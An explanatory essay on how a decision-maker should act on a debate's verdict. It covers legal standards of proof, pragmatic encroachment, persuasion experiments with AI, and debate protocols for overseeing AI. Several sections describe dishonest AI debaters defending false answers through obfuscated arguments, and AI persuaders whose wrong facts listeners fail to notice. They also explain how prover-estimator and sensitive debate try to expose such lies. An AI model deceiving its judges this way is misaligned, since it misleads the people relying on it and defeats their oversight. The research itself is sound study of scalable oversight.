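Kaplow objects to the usual standards of proof mainly because they are based on how likely it is that the defendant did wrong, when a legal system exists largely to influence what people do in the future. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them, such as a doctor's decision to accept a high-risk patient. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent and how much those acts matter, so it might be much stricter or much looser than 50%.

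A stricter standard can even produce more wrongful convictions. Suppose, with invented figures, that police investigate 100 crimes a year and courts convict an innocent person in 2% of cases, or two a year. A stricter standard lowers the rate to 1.5%, but it deters fewer criminals, so crimes rise to 200 and wrongful convictions rise to three.

This criticism matters for a laboratory that trains AI debaters on judges' verdicts, because the rule for awarding a win changes what the debaters learn to say. It matters little for the patient, because her threshold can't change which treatment she needs. Kaplow accepts that decisions about the future, such as whether to approve a drug, are much closer to choosing a medical treatment. A regulator may rightly approve a drug that helps fewer than half the people who take it, if it dramatically helps those it does help and its side effects are mild.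 Some legal scholars have extended the cost rule to preventive criminal sanctions, where the claim concerns a crime not yet committed. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) examines this proposal.

### Whether stakes change what one knows

Philosophers disagree about why the patient at 90% should hold back. One explanation is that she knows enough to believe the verdict but not enough to act on it. Another is that the harm a mistake could do prevents her from knowing that the verdict is true.

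In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) argue for the second explanation with two stories about a train. In the first, a traveller going to Providence for a holiday asks a stranger whether the train makes the small stops along the way, such as Foxboro. The stranger says it does, and that he was told so when he bought his ticket. Little depends on the answer, and she seems to know that the train stops there. In the second, her career depends on reaching Foxboro in time, and she overhears the same remark. Apparently she ought to check. Her evidence is the same in both stories, so if she knows in the first and not in the second, knowledge depends on more than evidence.

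They also give an argument that doesn't depend on these intuitions. If someone knows a claim, and knows that a certain act is best if the claim is true, she should also know that the act is best, and it would then be rational for her to do it. So if the act isn't rational, she didn't know the claim. A patient might be 90% sure that the operation is better but have a threshold of 99%. If the operation is better, having it is the best thing she can do, but given her uncertainty it would be irrational. By this argument, she doesn't know that the operation is better.

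In *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, Fantl and McGrath (2014) accept a strange consequence of this view. A museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy knows that it is, but a shipowner who reads the same placard when about to fill the ship with emigrants doesn't. By the same reasoning, a spectator could come away from a medical debate knowing that the operation is better, while the patient, who heard the same debate, does not.

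Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, also tie knowledge to action, but they reverse the explanation. In their view, lack of knowledge explains why acting on a claim is improper. They hold that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. They imagine a doctor who performs an operation that is worth the risk, reasoning that the patient will not die. The doctor does the right thing for a bad reason, because he doesn't know that the patient will survive.

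The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people constantly and rightly act without knowing which option will turn out best, by weighing the chances against what they could lose. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that a driver at a fork in the road may turn left because she knows that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, even though she doesn't know that it is there. This distinction is helpful for someone acting on a debate. A patient can take tablets because she thinks they will help her or because she thinks debates like this one are usually right. If she has only the second reason in mind, she is more likely to notice when the tablets aren't working.

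The philosopher Jessica Brown denies that knowledge is always enough, or always necessary, to justify acting on a belief. *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (Brown 2008) describes a surgeon who has examined a patient and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. With the patient already on the table, she still stops to read the notes, because removing the wrong kidney would be a disaster. In another case, a woman relies on an online train timetable, unaware that a hacker has replaced it with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Many philosophers would say that she was too lucky to know when the train left, but she was right to rely on what she read.

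Defenders of the link can reply that the surgeon doesn't know, given the stakes. Brown points out that they can't use this reply if the link is supposed to prove that stakes affect knowledge. She also describes a bet in which a woman who knows she was born in England would win a million-millionth of a penny if she was and lose £3 if she wasn't. The bet is bad even though the stakes are low, and Hawthorne and Stanley concede that stakes can't explain such cases. The threshold formula can, because it depends on the ratio of the two costs, which is enormous even though both costs are tiny. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, considers a compromise in which knowledge supplies reasons for action, but something else can defeat those reasons when a mistake would have serious consequences.

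Brown's argument seems stronger, since the cost rule already explains why the surgeon should check, without denying that she knows which kidney it is. The dispute matters little to the patient, because both sides agree that she should hold back at 90%. It matters more when someone reports a verdict to another person, because a spectator who says "we know the operation is better" may be using a standard of certainty that is high enough only for a spectator.

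### Waiting, checking and trying

The threshold formula compares only two options, but people who have just heard a debate usually have others. The surgeon, for example, can read her notes before deciding whether to operate. The value of these other options depends on whether they could change the decision.

The patient who is 90% sure that the operation is right faces a loss of 99 if she acts wrongly and 1 if she wrongly holds back. If she holds back now, her expected loss is 0.9. One more independent debate of the same quality would not help her, because even a verdict for the operation would make her only 98.8% sure, and she would still hold back. Suppose instead that she waits for two more such debates and has the operation only if both favour it. There is a 73% chance that both will, which would make her 99.86% sure. Her expected loss under this plan is 0.27, which is 0.63 lower than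 if she holds back now.

She can stop if the first of the two debates goes against the operation, so she will need about 1.8 debates on average. If she loses 0.1 per debate in fees and delay, the plan is well worth following. If her illness is getting worse and she loses 0.4 per debate, she should decide now. Fantl and McGrath give an everyday example in which checking isn't worthwhile. A traveller clearly remembers that his train leaves at five. He could take the seven o'clock train if he missed it, and he would have to wait on the phone for 35 minutes to make sure of the time.

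Someone who has passed the threshold knows which option is better if they must choose now, but waiting for more evidence can still be better than choosing now. Linköping University's *Meeting 13*, a set of lecture slides, describes a court that has reached the 98% certainty it needs but suspects that further evidence might change its decision. The patient could be in the same position. If she is 99.5% sure, having the operation immediately has an expected loss of about 0.50. One more debate would reduce this to 0.15, because a verdict against the operation would lower her confidence to 96% and she would cancel.

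She needs to be less sure to start a trial she can stop than to make a full commitment. Suppose a six-month course of tablets would mean a loss of 9 if they didn't suit her, and doing without them would mean a loss of 1 if they did. She would need to be 90% sure before committing to the full course. But if a first week would reliably show whether they suited her, and would mean a loss of only 0.5 if they didn't, she could start once her credence passed 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. She can't try out an operation or undo it, but she can usually have it later, so she has a reason to try the tablets first if the delay is safe.

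### The missing error rate

The patient can set the threshold using only her own view, however rough, of how bad each mistake would be. To estimate the likelihood ratio, she needs a record of past debates on similar questions, and for many of the questions on which people most want help, nobody has the answers needed to check the verdicts.

Even where answers exist, a demanding threshold requires a very long record. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in an answer, a patient needs a debate that is wrong no more than about 1% of the time. To be 95% confident that it is this reliable, she would need to see roughly 300 past debates without a single mistake. She could instead combine three debates that are each right 90% of the time, but this works only if all three rarely go wrong together. To be 95% confident of that, she would need a record of about 400 questions, each debated three times, with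 no case in which all three debates supported the same false answer. It is also unclear how far a record from settled questions applies to unsettled ones.

Kaplow admits that his approach needs evidence that isn't readily available. He replies that the familiar legal standards need much the same information, because a court can't tell whether a claim is more likely than not true without some idea of how common such claims are and how often they produce the kind of evidence presented. The same reply works for debate. Someone who decides to act whenever a debate convinces her is also relying on an error rate, though she hasn't asked what it is.

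The patient may need only a rough range for how often debates like hers are right. If she starts at 50% and thinks the range is 75% to 95%, her credence after the verdict should be in the same range. She can take tablets that require a credence of 20%, and she should refuse an operation that requires 99%. She needs a better estimate only for a choice with a threshold between 75% and 95%. But she has to be right about the range. If skilled debaters can win as often with false answers as with true ones, the range should include 50%, and the verdict might give her no evidence.

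## The view that being convinced by a debate proves little

A patient who feels 95% sure of the drugs after a debate may simply have heard a very good speaker. Sceptics think this happens so often that her conviction should hardly affect what she does.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, when he was young. It seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several more rounds. In effect, he was judging a written debate and agreeing with whoever had spoken last.

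Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other eccentric historians. Some argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. If four incompatible theories each seem practically proven, at least three are wrong. Alexander decided he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say. He knows he would judge the arguments badly, so he doesn't try to evaluate them. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness.

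### If the claim were false

Alexander's reasoning implies that a judge should ask whether the debate would have convinced her even if the claim were false. If it would have done so just as easily, her conviction is no evidence and she should keep her prior. This test applies the likelihood ratio to her own state of mind. Suppose a gifted specialist would convince the patient 95% of the time when the drugs are better and 90% of the time when they aren't. Being convinced should then raise her credence from 45% to 46%, however sure she feels. If he could convince her only 20% of the time when the drugs aren't better, being convinced should raise her credence to 80%.

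She can't observe how she would have reacted if the drugs had been worse, but she can look for clues. She can consider how often skilled arguers have convinced her of things that can't all be true, which is how Alexander noticed the problem in himself. She can also have the two specialists swap sides and argue again. If the same specialist convinces her both times, she is probably responding to the speaker.

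Alexander overstates his conclusion when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a clever argument about the Bronze Age is right. An argument that carries no information should leave his credence unchanged, and that credence may be very low but isn't zero.

He applies the rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and in most cases he trusts his own reasoning. He also accepts that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. Medicine is one of the fields he considers deceptive, because a theory that blames a disease on some obscure chemical can sound very convincing and still be false. He approves of doctors who wait for repeated studies and reviews before they believe anything new.

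The patient could do the same and take whichever treatment the medical guidelines recommend. But if the guidelines leave the choice to her, she has no equivalent of the professors to rely on. If she then keeps her prior, she is acting on a slight preference for the operation that she formed after a little reading.

### Persuasion by AI systems

A judge is more likely to accept a false claim from a better arguer, and AI systems now argue better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI,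 and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
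| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their results improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p.

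The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

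Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's facts were wrong, which is the most useful finding for the sceptic. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and a listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relation.

But these experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, because no opponent was there to point out the wrong facts. The proposals also had no agreed right answer, and persuaders argued only in favour of them. The study shows how strongly a skilled arguer can move people, but applying the test of a false claim also requires knowing whether the same arguer could have moved them as far in the other direction. The result on speed is mildly encouraging for debate, since a designer can limit how much each side writes.

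The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But this fading doesn't help someone who acts while still persuaded, for example by booking an operation the same afternoon.

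### Short falsehoods and long corrections

An opponent may not help much if the falsehood is simple and the truth is complicated. *The limits of AI safety via debate* gives the example of the belief that tariffs help a country's economy. According to the essay, one sentence can make such a belief appealing, but explaining what is wrong with it takes some economics.

The patient might find the claim "The operation removes the problem and the drugs only hide it" appealing in the same way. Suppose correcting it takes a ten-step explanation of how her disease works, and she has a 95% chance of accepting each step. She then has only about a 60% chance of accepting the whole correction. Each step also gives the other specialist another point to attack.

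Rohin Shah, who had criticised Kovařík and Carey's definition, disagreed with the essay, and its author added his replies to the text. Shah mainly argued that the honest debater doesn't have to explain the whole truth, because finding a large enough flaw in the false claim is sufficient. The drugs' defender could say that the disease often returns after surgery. The author largely accepted this, and they agreed that whether debate works depends on whether the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is true.

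Their hardest case was a debate in which both debaters know that present-day physics is fundamentally mistaken. The honest debater can start by exposing inconsistencies and introduce the new theory gradually, but a judge who stops early will still find the liar more plausible. The patient faces a similar difficulty. Exposing a flaw in the argument for the operation removes a reason to have it but doesn't give her a reason to take the drugs. She is back at 45%, which is fine if she can wait but doesn't help if she has to choose that day.

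In an interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes agreed that persuasive falsehoods are a problem for debate, but she thought people read too much into how dismal political debates are. She said hardly anyone has tried to design debate rules that favour the truth. Some rules are also possible with AI debaters but not with people. For example, a judge can save a copy of a debater from early in the debate and question it later. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the meantime, so it can't adjust its story to fit. Barnes added that a win in a single debate is evidence only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

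### What opposed parties will disclose

Economists have worked out conditions under which the losing side would have raised them. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) considers parties whose evidence is verifiable, so they can withhold it but can't fake it.

Suppose ten patients like this one have taken the drugs, and the drugs worked for seven. A specialist who wants her to take them has all ten records and can choose which to show her. If she knows there are ten, and counts every record he withholds as a failure, he will show her all seven successes, because each one raises her estimate. She arrives at the true figure of seven in ten without hearing from an opponent. The surprising part of Milgrom and Roberts's result is that competition may be unnecessary when the person deciding is shrewd and knows both what evidence exists and what the interested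 party wants.

A trusting patient who sees seven successes and no failures would conclude that the drugs always work. She isn't suspicious enough to wonder about the other three records, but an opponent can show them to her. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties isn't generally enough to lead an unsophisticated or badly informed judge to the truth, but that it can make up for her shortcomings if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version of this requirement, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

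When that holds, it is a good answer to Alexander. If the drugs had been the worse treatment, the other specialist would have had records showing it and a reason to produce them, so the patient would have been much harder to convince. Alexander's own experience doesn't quite refute this, because he couldn't check what either Velikovsky or his critics told him about the ancient Near East.

The requirement fails if the best choice is no treatment and both specialists earn money only by treating, because then neither wants the truth known. Even if a party wants to disclose everything, that isn't enough if the debate ends before he can, as with the questions that were hard for short debates.

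Vaccari (2023) points out that the classic result depends on false reports having a prohibitive downside for the people who make them, whereas in many situations the downside is only moderate. When misreporting has no downside, the judge may learn nothing, as in the babbling equilibrium.

In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that when parties must pay to disclose evidence, adding a second party can leave the judge worse off, even if both are honest. They start from the fact that two people who disagree each expect good evidence to move the other towards their own view. Suppose two specialists disagree about a patient, and each would have to pay for a scan to prove his point. Each expects even his rival's scan to move the patient towards his own view, so he has less reason to pay for one himself. The patient may end up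 with less evidence than a single specialist would have given her.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The economists' result also assumes that the honest party has the decisive evidence. Barnes, who worked on debate with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, reported in 2020 that an honest debater may lack such evidence even when he knows the other side is wrong. In their experiments, people who knew a lot of physics debated physics problems in front of online workers who knew very little. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with the kind of obfuscated argument mentioned earlier, a long argument in which one step was false and neither debater could tell which.

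Suppose one specialist argues for the operation in 100 steps, and the argument fails if any step is false. The other specialist knows from experience that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks plausible to him. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The other 99% of the time, the patient checks the step, finds nothing wrong with it, and thinks less of him for objecting.

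A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical to her. If she starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, finding one good step lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49.7%. After 50 good steps, the chance is still 33%. She has to check 99 of the 100 steps to get it down to 1%, so the debate has saved her almost no work.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of Barnes's from mathematics. Quick tests can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding a divisor. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She sorts all its possible divisors into ranges and says that none contains an actual divisor. Bob has run a test and knows that she is wrong, but to name the range she is wrong about, he would have to find a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for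 the numbers used in cryptography. In the earlier debate about the number of primes below a million, Bob could always name the false half because the theory gave him unlimited computing power.

One possible solution is to make Alice write down every step and have someone check them all. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a version people can check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The essay gives this as the reason for wanting debates that explore only part of an argument, but such debates can miss a flaw.

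This problem is worse than the one Alexander described, because here even experts can't find the flaw. Alexander knew too little to judge the arguments, but an expert judge might have managed. The problem also undermines Christiano's rule that a judge should assume a debater could defend any claim the opponent doesn't challenge, since the opponent may simply have had no specific objection to make.

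### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by letting Bob express doubt without having to say where the flaw is. In their game, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Guan and Hou trained their small models for a version of this game.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob says how probable he thinks "yes" is. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
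2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A random draw from those probabilities gives each claim an answer, and an agreed rule combines the answers into one for the larger question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
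4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that claim.
5. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the judgement takes the place of the random draw. The rewards grow from round to round, so this one counts most.

In the 100-step argument, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. He therefore gives the conclusion no chance of being right, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing from her false argument, even though Bob never found the flaw.

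The general proof shows that Bob, with computing power not too far above Alice's, can always choose probabilities that she can't tell from the truth on average. Doing this is practical only if Alice splits each question into a few claims, because each extra claim multiplies Bob's work by about eight.

But Bob can give the same reply when all 100 steps are true. Alice can then prove him wrong about any step, but only by 0.01, which is too little to distinguish her from a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover wins only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Here ρ is a fixed number, and smaller is better.

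Suppose the patient accepts that the drugs are better if most of 90 published trials soundly support them, and 60 do. If 15 of those 60 trials (a quarter) were flawed, the majority would be lost, so ρ is 4. In the chain of 100 steps, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 100.

An honest prover can win against any estimator if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it. The estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The rules therefore err on the side of rejecting true claims. If the patient's specialist loses under these rules, the patient learns less than she would from a win, because his claim may be false, or it may be true but rest on an unstable argument.

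The advantage of honesty can also be very small. An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the depth of the debate, meaning the number of times the debaters move to a smaller claim. With ρ at 4 and d at 5, that is 1/4,096, while the final round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Training would have to respond reliably to an advantage that small.

The protocol therefore removes much of the benefit of hiding a flaw, but only on average across many questions. Alexander could accept the theorem and still refuse to act on any particular debate.

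The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and repaired the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Experts had missed a flaw in their own long argument, although in this case others were able to find it.

### Sensitive debate

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then proposed simpler rules with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but now she must say which of them are true, and her answers must imply her conclusion. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the smaller claims, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the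 same calculation, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Bob can test Alice's argument without knowing where the flaw is, or even whether there is one. Suppose Alice says that 60 of the 90 trials soundly support the drugs, but the true number is 45 or fewer. She must then have misdescribed at least 15 of the 60, so a trial picked at random from them has at least a one in four chance of being misdescribed. If she says instead that 50 trials out of 99 support the drugs, a single bad trial would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, and under these rules he can reject the argument as too sensitive.

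At each level, a false answer leads to another false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. One run of the debate therefore exposes a liar with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. Because this chance is small, the debaters repeat the debate, and Alice has to win every time. The table shows what this requires when ρ is 4 and each claim splits into 90.

| Levels | Chance that one run exposes a false answer | Runs needed for a 99% chance | Final claims in the whole argument |
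|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1/4 | 17 | 90 |
| 2 | at least 1/16 | 72 | 8,100 |
| 3 | at least 1/64 | 293 | 729,000 |
| 5 | at least 1/1,024 | about 4,700 | about 5.9 billion |

Each run ends with a human judgement unless Alice has already lost. Nearly 300 judgements is a lot to ask of a patient, but far fewer than 729,000.

This format comes closer than any other described so far to passing the test of a false claim. If Alice's answer is wrong, she gets through 293 runs at most 1% of the time, however well she argues, and this limit holds for each question, not just on average. The judge sees only one small claim per run, so she never has to resist an eloquent speech. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

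Under the same assumptions, the number of verdicts can't be reduced much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if human judgement can be used only by asking for verdicts on particular claims, the number needed must also grow in proportion to ρ^d. With three levels and a ρ of 4 throughout, Bob and the judge need at least 52 verdicts between them to be right 90% of the time. For some arguments, the method saves no effort. The argument that the drug suits the patient, which holds only if all twenty conditions do, has a ρ of 20, so it would take 90 runs to be 99% sure of catching a lie, which is more work for the judge than checking all twenty conditions.

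Alice must also be able to find an argument that is stable at every level and answer every smaller claim in it correctly. Everyone has to agree in advance on a rule for how the smaller claims settle the larger one, and medicine rarely has such a rule. Counting trials gives a study of 40 people the same weight as a study of 4,000, and specialists who reject that rule could agree about every trial and still disagree about the conclusion.

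The proof also defines the person's judgement of the final claim as correct. Suppose instead that she wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time. An honest Alice would then get through 293 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but she would then need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one. More runs won't correct a systematic mistake, such as a belief that newer drugs are always safer.

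## Do judges end closer to the truth?

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on the next verdict, because a judge who happened to know about one disease may know nothing about another. It may not matter to someone who only wants this verdict to be correct.

Experimenters can measure how much a debate affects judges' final answers by giving the same debate to judges who start on opposite sides. If the debate alone determines their answers, both groups will end up equally accurate. If their earlier beliefs alone determine them, the gap in accuracy will stay the same. The gap can also close because the debate confused everyone, so experimenters also need to check whether both groups ended up near the truth or near 50%.

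### People who started with the wrong idea

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test with 507 people and eight language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. (The same group ran the experiment on whether models argue better for what they believe.) They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific developments that most people know little about.

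In one case, people first said whether they thought anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. One was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea looked unworkable. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. A comparison group questioned a consultant instead. About half the participants in each group had the wrong general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft didn't exist.

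Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate, because that group happened to start with unusually many wrong answers. Two of the other experiments began in the same way before adding a group discussion. Across all three, 324 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is better evidence that debate helps, because it comes from a larger sample.

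The pooled figures also show where the gain came from.

| | Started wrong, switched to the right answer | Started right, switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| After a consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected no more of the wrong answers than consultancy did, and perhaps fewer, but it turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones. People who changed their minds after a debate were right to do so 70% of the time, compared with 47% after a consultancy.

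Earlier beliefs still mattered a great deal. Among the original 92, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% for people with the right general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% for people with the wrong one, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 26. The debates helped the second group most by Shah's standard, but failed it by Kovařík and Carey's, because its accuracy was still close to chance.

The supersonic debate suggests that a short exchange can help by reminding readers of something they already know. The honest debater mentioned Concorde, which many readers have presumably heard of, and the opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist. A reader who remembers Concorde can settle that dispute herself. But a patient choosing between treatments may have no such memory to draw on.

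Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people to judge one statement before the debate and a different statement on the same topic after it. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

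### People with strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had judges assess claims about COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. From 650 people, the researchers picked 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

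Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges gained about seven points from debate and lost about seven from consultancy. Sceptics gained seven points from debate and five from consultancy, and the difference between their final scores in the two formats could easily be due to chance.

Here too, debate helped mostly by keeping judges from giving up correct answers. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Rahman and colleagues then grouped the judges by their initial confidence.

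| Initial confidence | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 12% | 41% | 62% | 54% |
| 40% to 70% | 20% | 36% | 50% | 47% |
| Above 70% | 13% | 27% | 33% | 42% |

The differences in how many right answers judges abandoned are all statistically significant, but none of the differences in how many wrong answers they corrected is. Judges who began very sure of a wrong answer were the hardest to help. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that less confident people gained about four points more from debate than confident ones, but their sample was too small to rule out chance.

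Debate also left the COVID-19 judges better calibrated. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The judges were still overconfident after debates, and would have scored 0.21 if they had given the same answers but always claimed to be 70% sure.

In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence after a consultancy was 73 out of 100, although only 49% of the answers were right. After a debate, average confidence was 68 and 58% of the answers were right. More confident judgements were still more accurate. Only 28% of judgements after a debate were made with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right, compared with 61% of all judgements in that analysis. A patient who needs to be 80% sure to have an operation, and feels 85% sure after such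 a debate, should therefore hold back.

One weakness of the COVID-19 study is that Rahman and colleagues chose its 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, partly for their thoughtful engagement. The debate judges were more practised and perhaps more careful. Initial accuracy was similar in both conditions, so they didn't start out knowing much more, but they may have been better at using what they heard. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people in each condition, and still found that debate turned fewer right answers into wrong ones than consultancy did. The conference version of the COVID-19 study adds human judges on climate claims, and there Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

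### How good is the adviser she would otherwise have?

Consultancy looks bad in both studies partly because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A patient's own doctor is presumably right more often than that.

The COVID-19 results allow a rough correction. Of the judges who heard a consultant, 84% ended up right when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when the consultant argued for the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant who was right 90% of the time, about 79% of them would end up right, compared with 70% after a debate. The two methods would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

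So these judges would have done better with one adviser than with a debate if the adviser was competent and honest. They needed an opponent when they had no good reason to think the adviser was both. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for that situation, because a system rewarded in training for persuading people may not stay right 70% of the time.

The judges were poor at telling whether a consultant was right. Among judges who disagreed with the consultant, 75% were persuaded to switch when the consultant was right, and 51% when the consultant was wrong. Being persuaded by a lone adviser was therefore only weak evidence that the adviser was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. It would raise a patient's confidence in the adviser's answer from 50% to 60%.

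### Language models as judges

Debate helps some language models and harms others. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no belief to start with, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate, a statistically significant gain. It corrected 13 wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected five and changed 17 to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, which narrowly missed significance. Its accuracy fell slightly more after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

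These models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. To create judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was right and fell from 13% to 8% when it was wrong. For GPT-5.2, the accuracy gap between the version given the right belief and the version given the wrong one grew from 70 points to 94. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way, and the accuracy of its misled version rose from 4% to 20%.

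It is hard to say how much this has to do with belief. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model that kept its wrong answer may just have been following the first half of the instructions. Agreement with the assigned belief also added about ten points to a model's stated confidence, while being right added only 3.5.

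Three small open models lost accuracy after debates, although the loss was significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Argument order explains much of the loss. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83% and 42%. Greater honesty from the debaters would not correct this bias toward the side that comes first.

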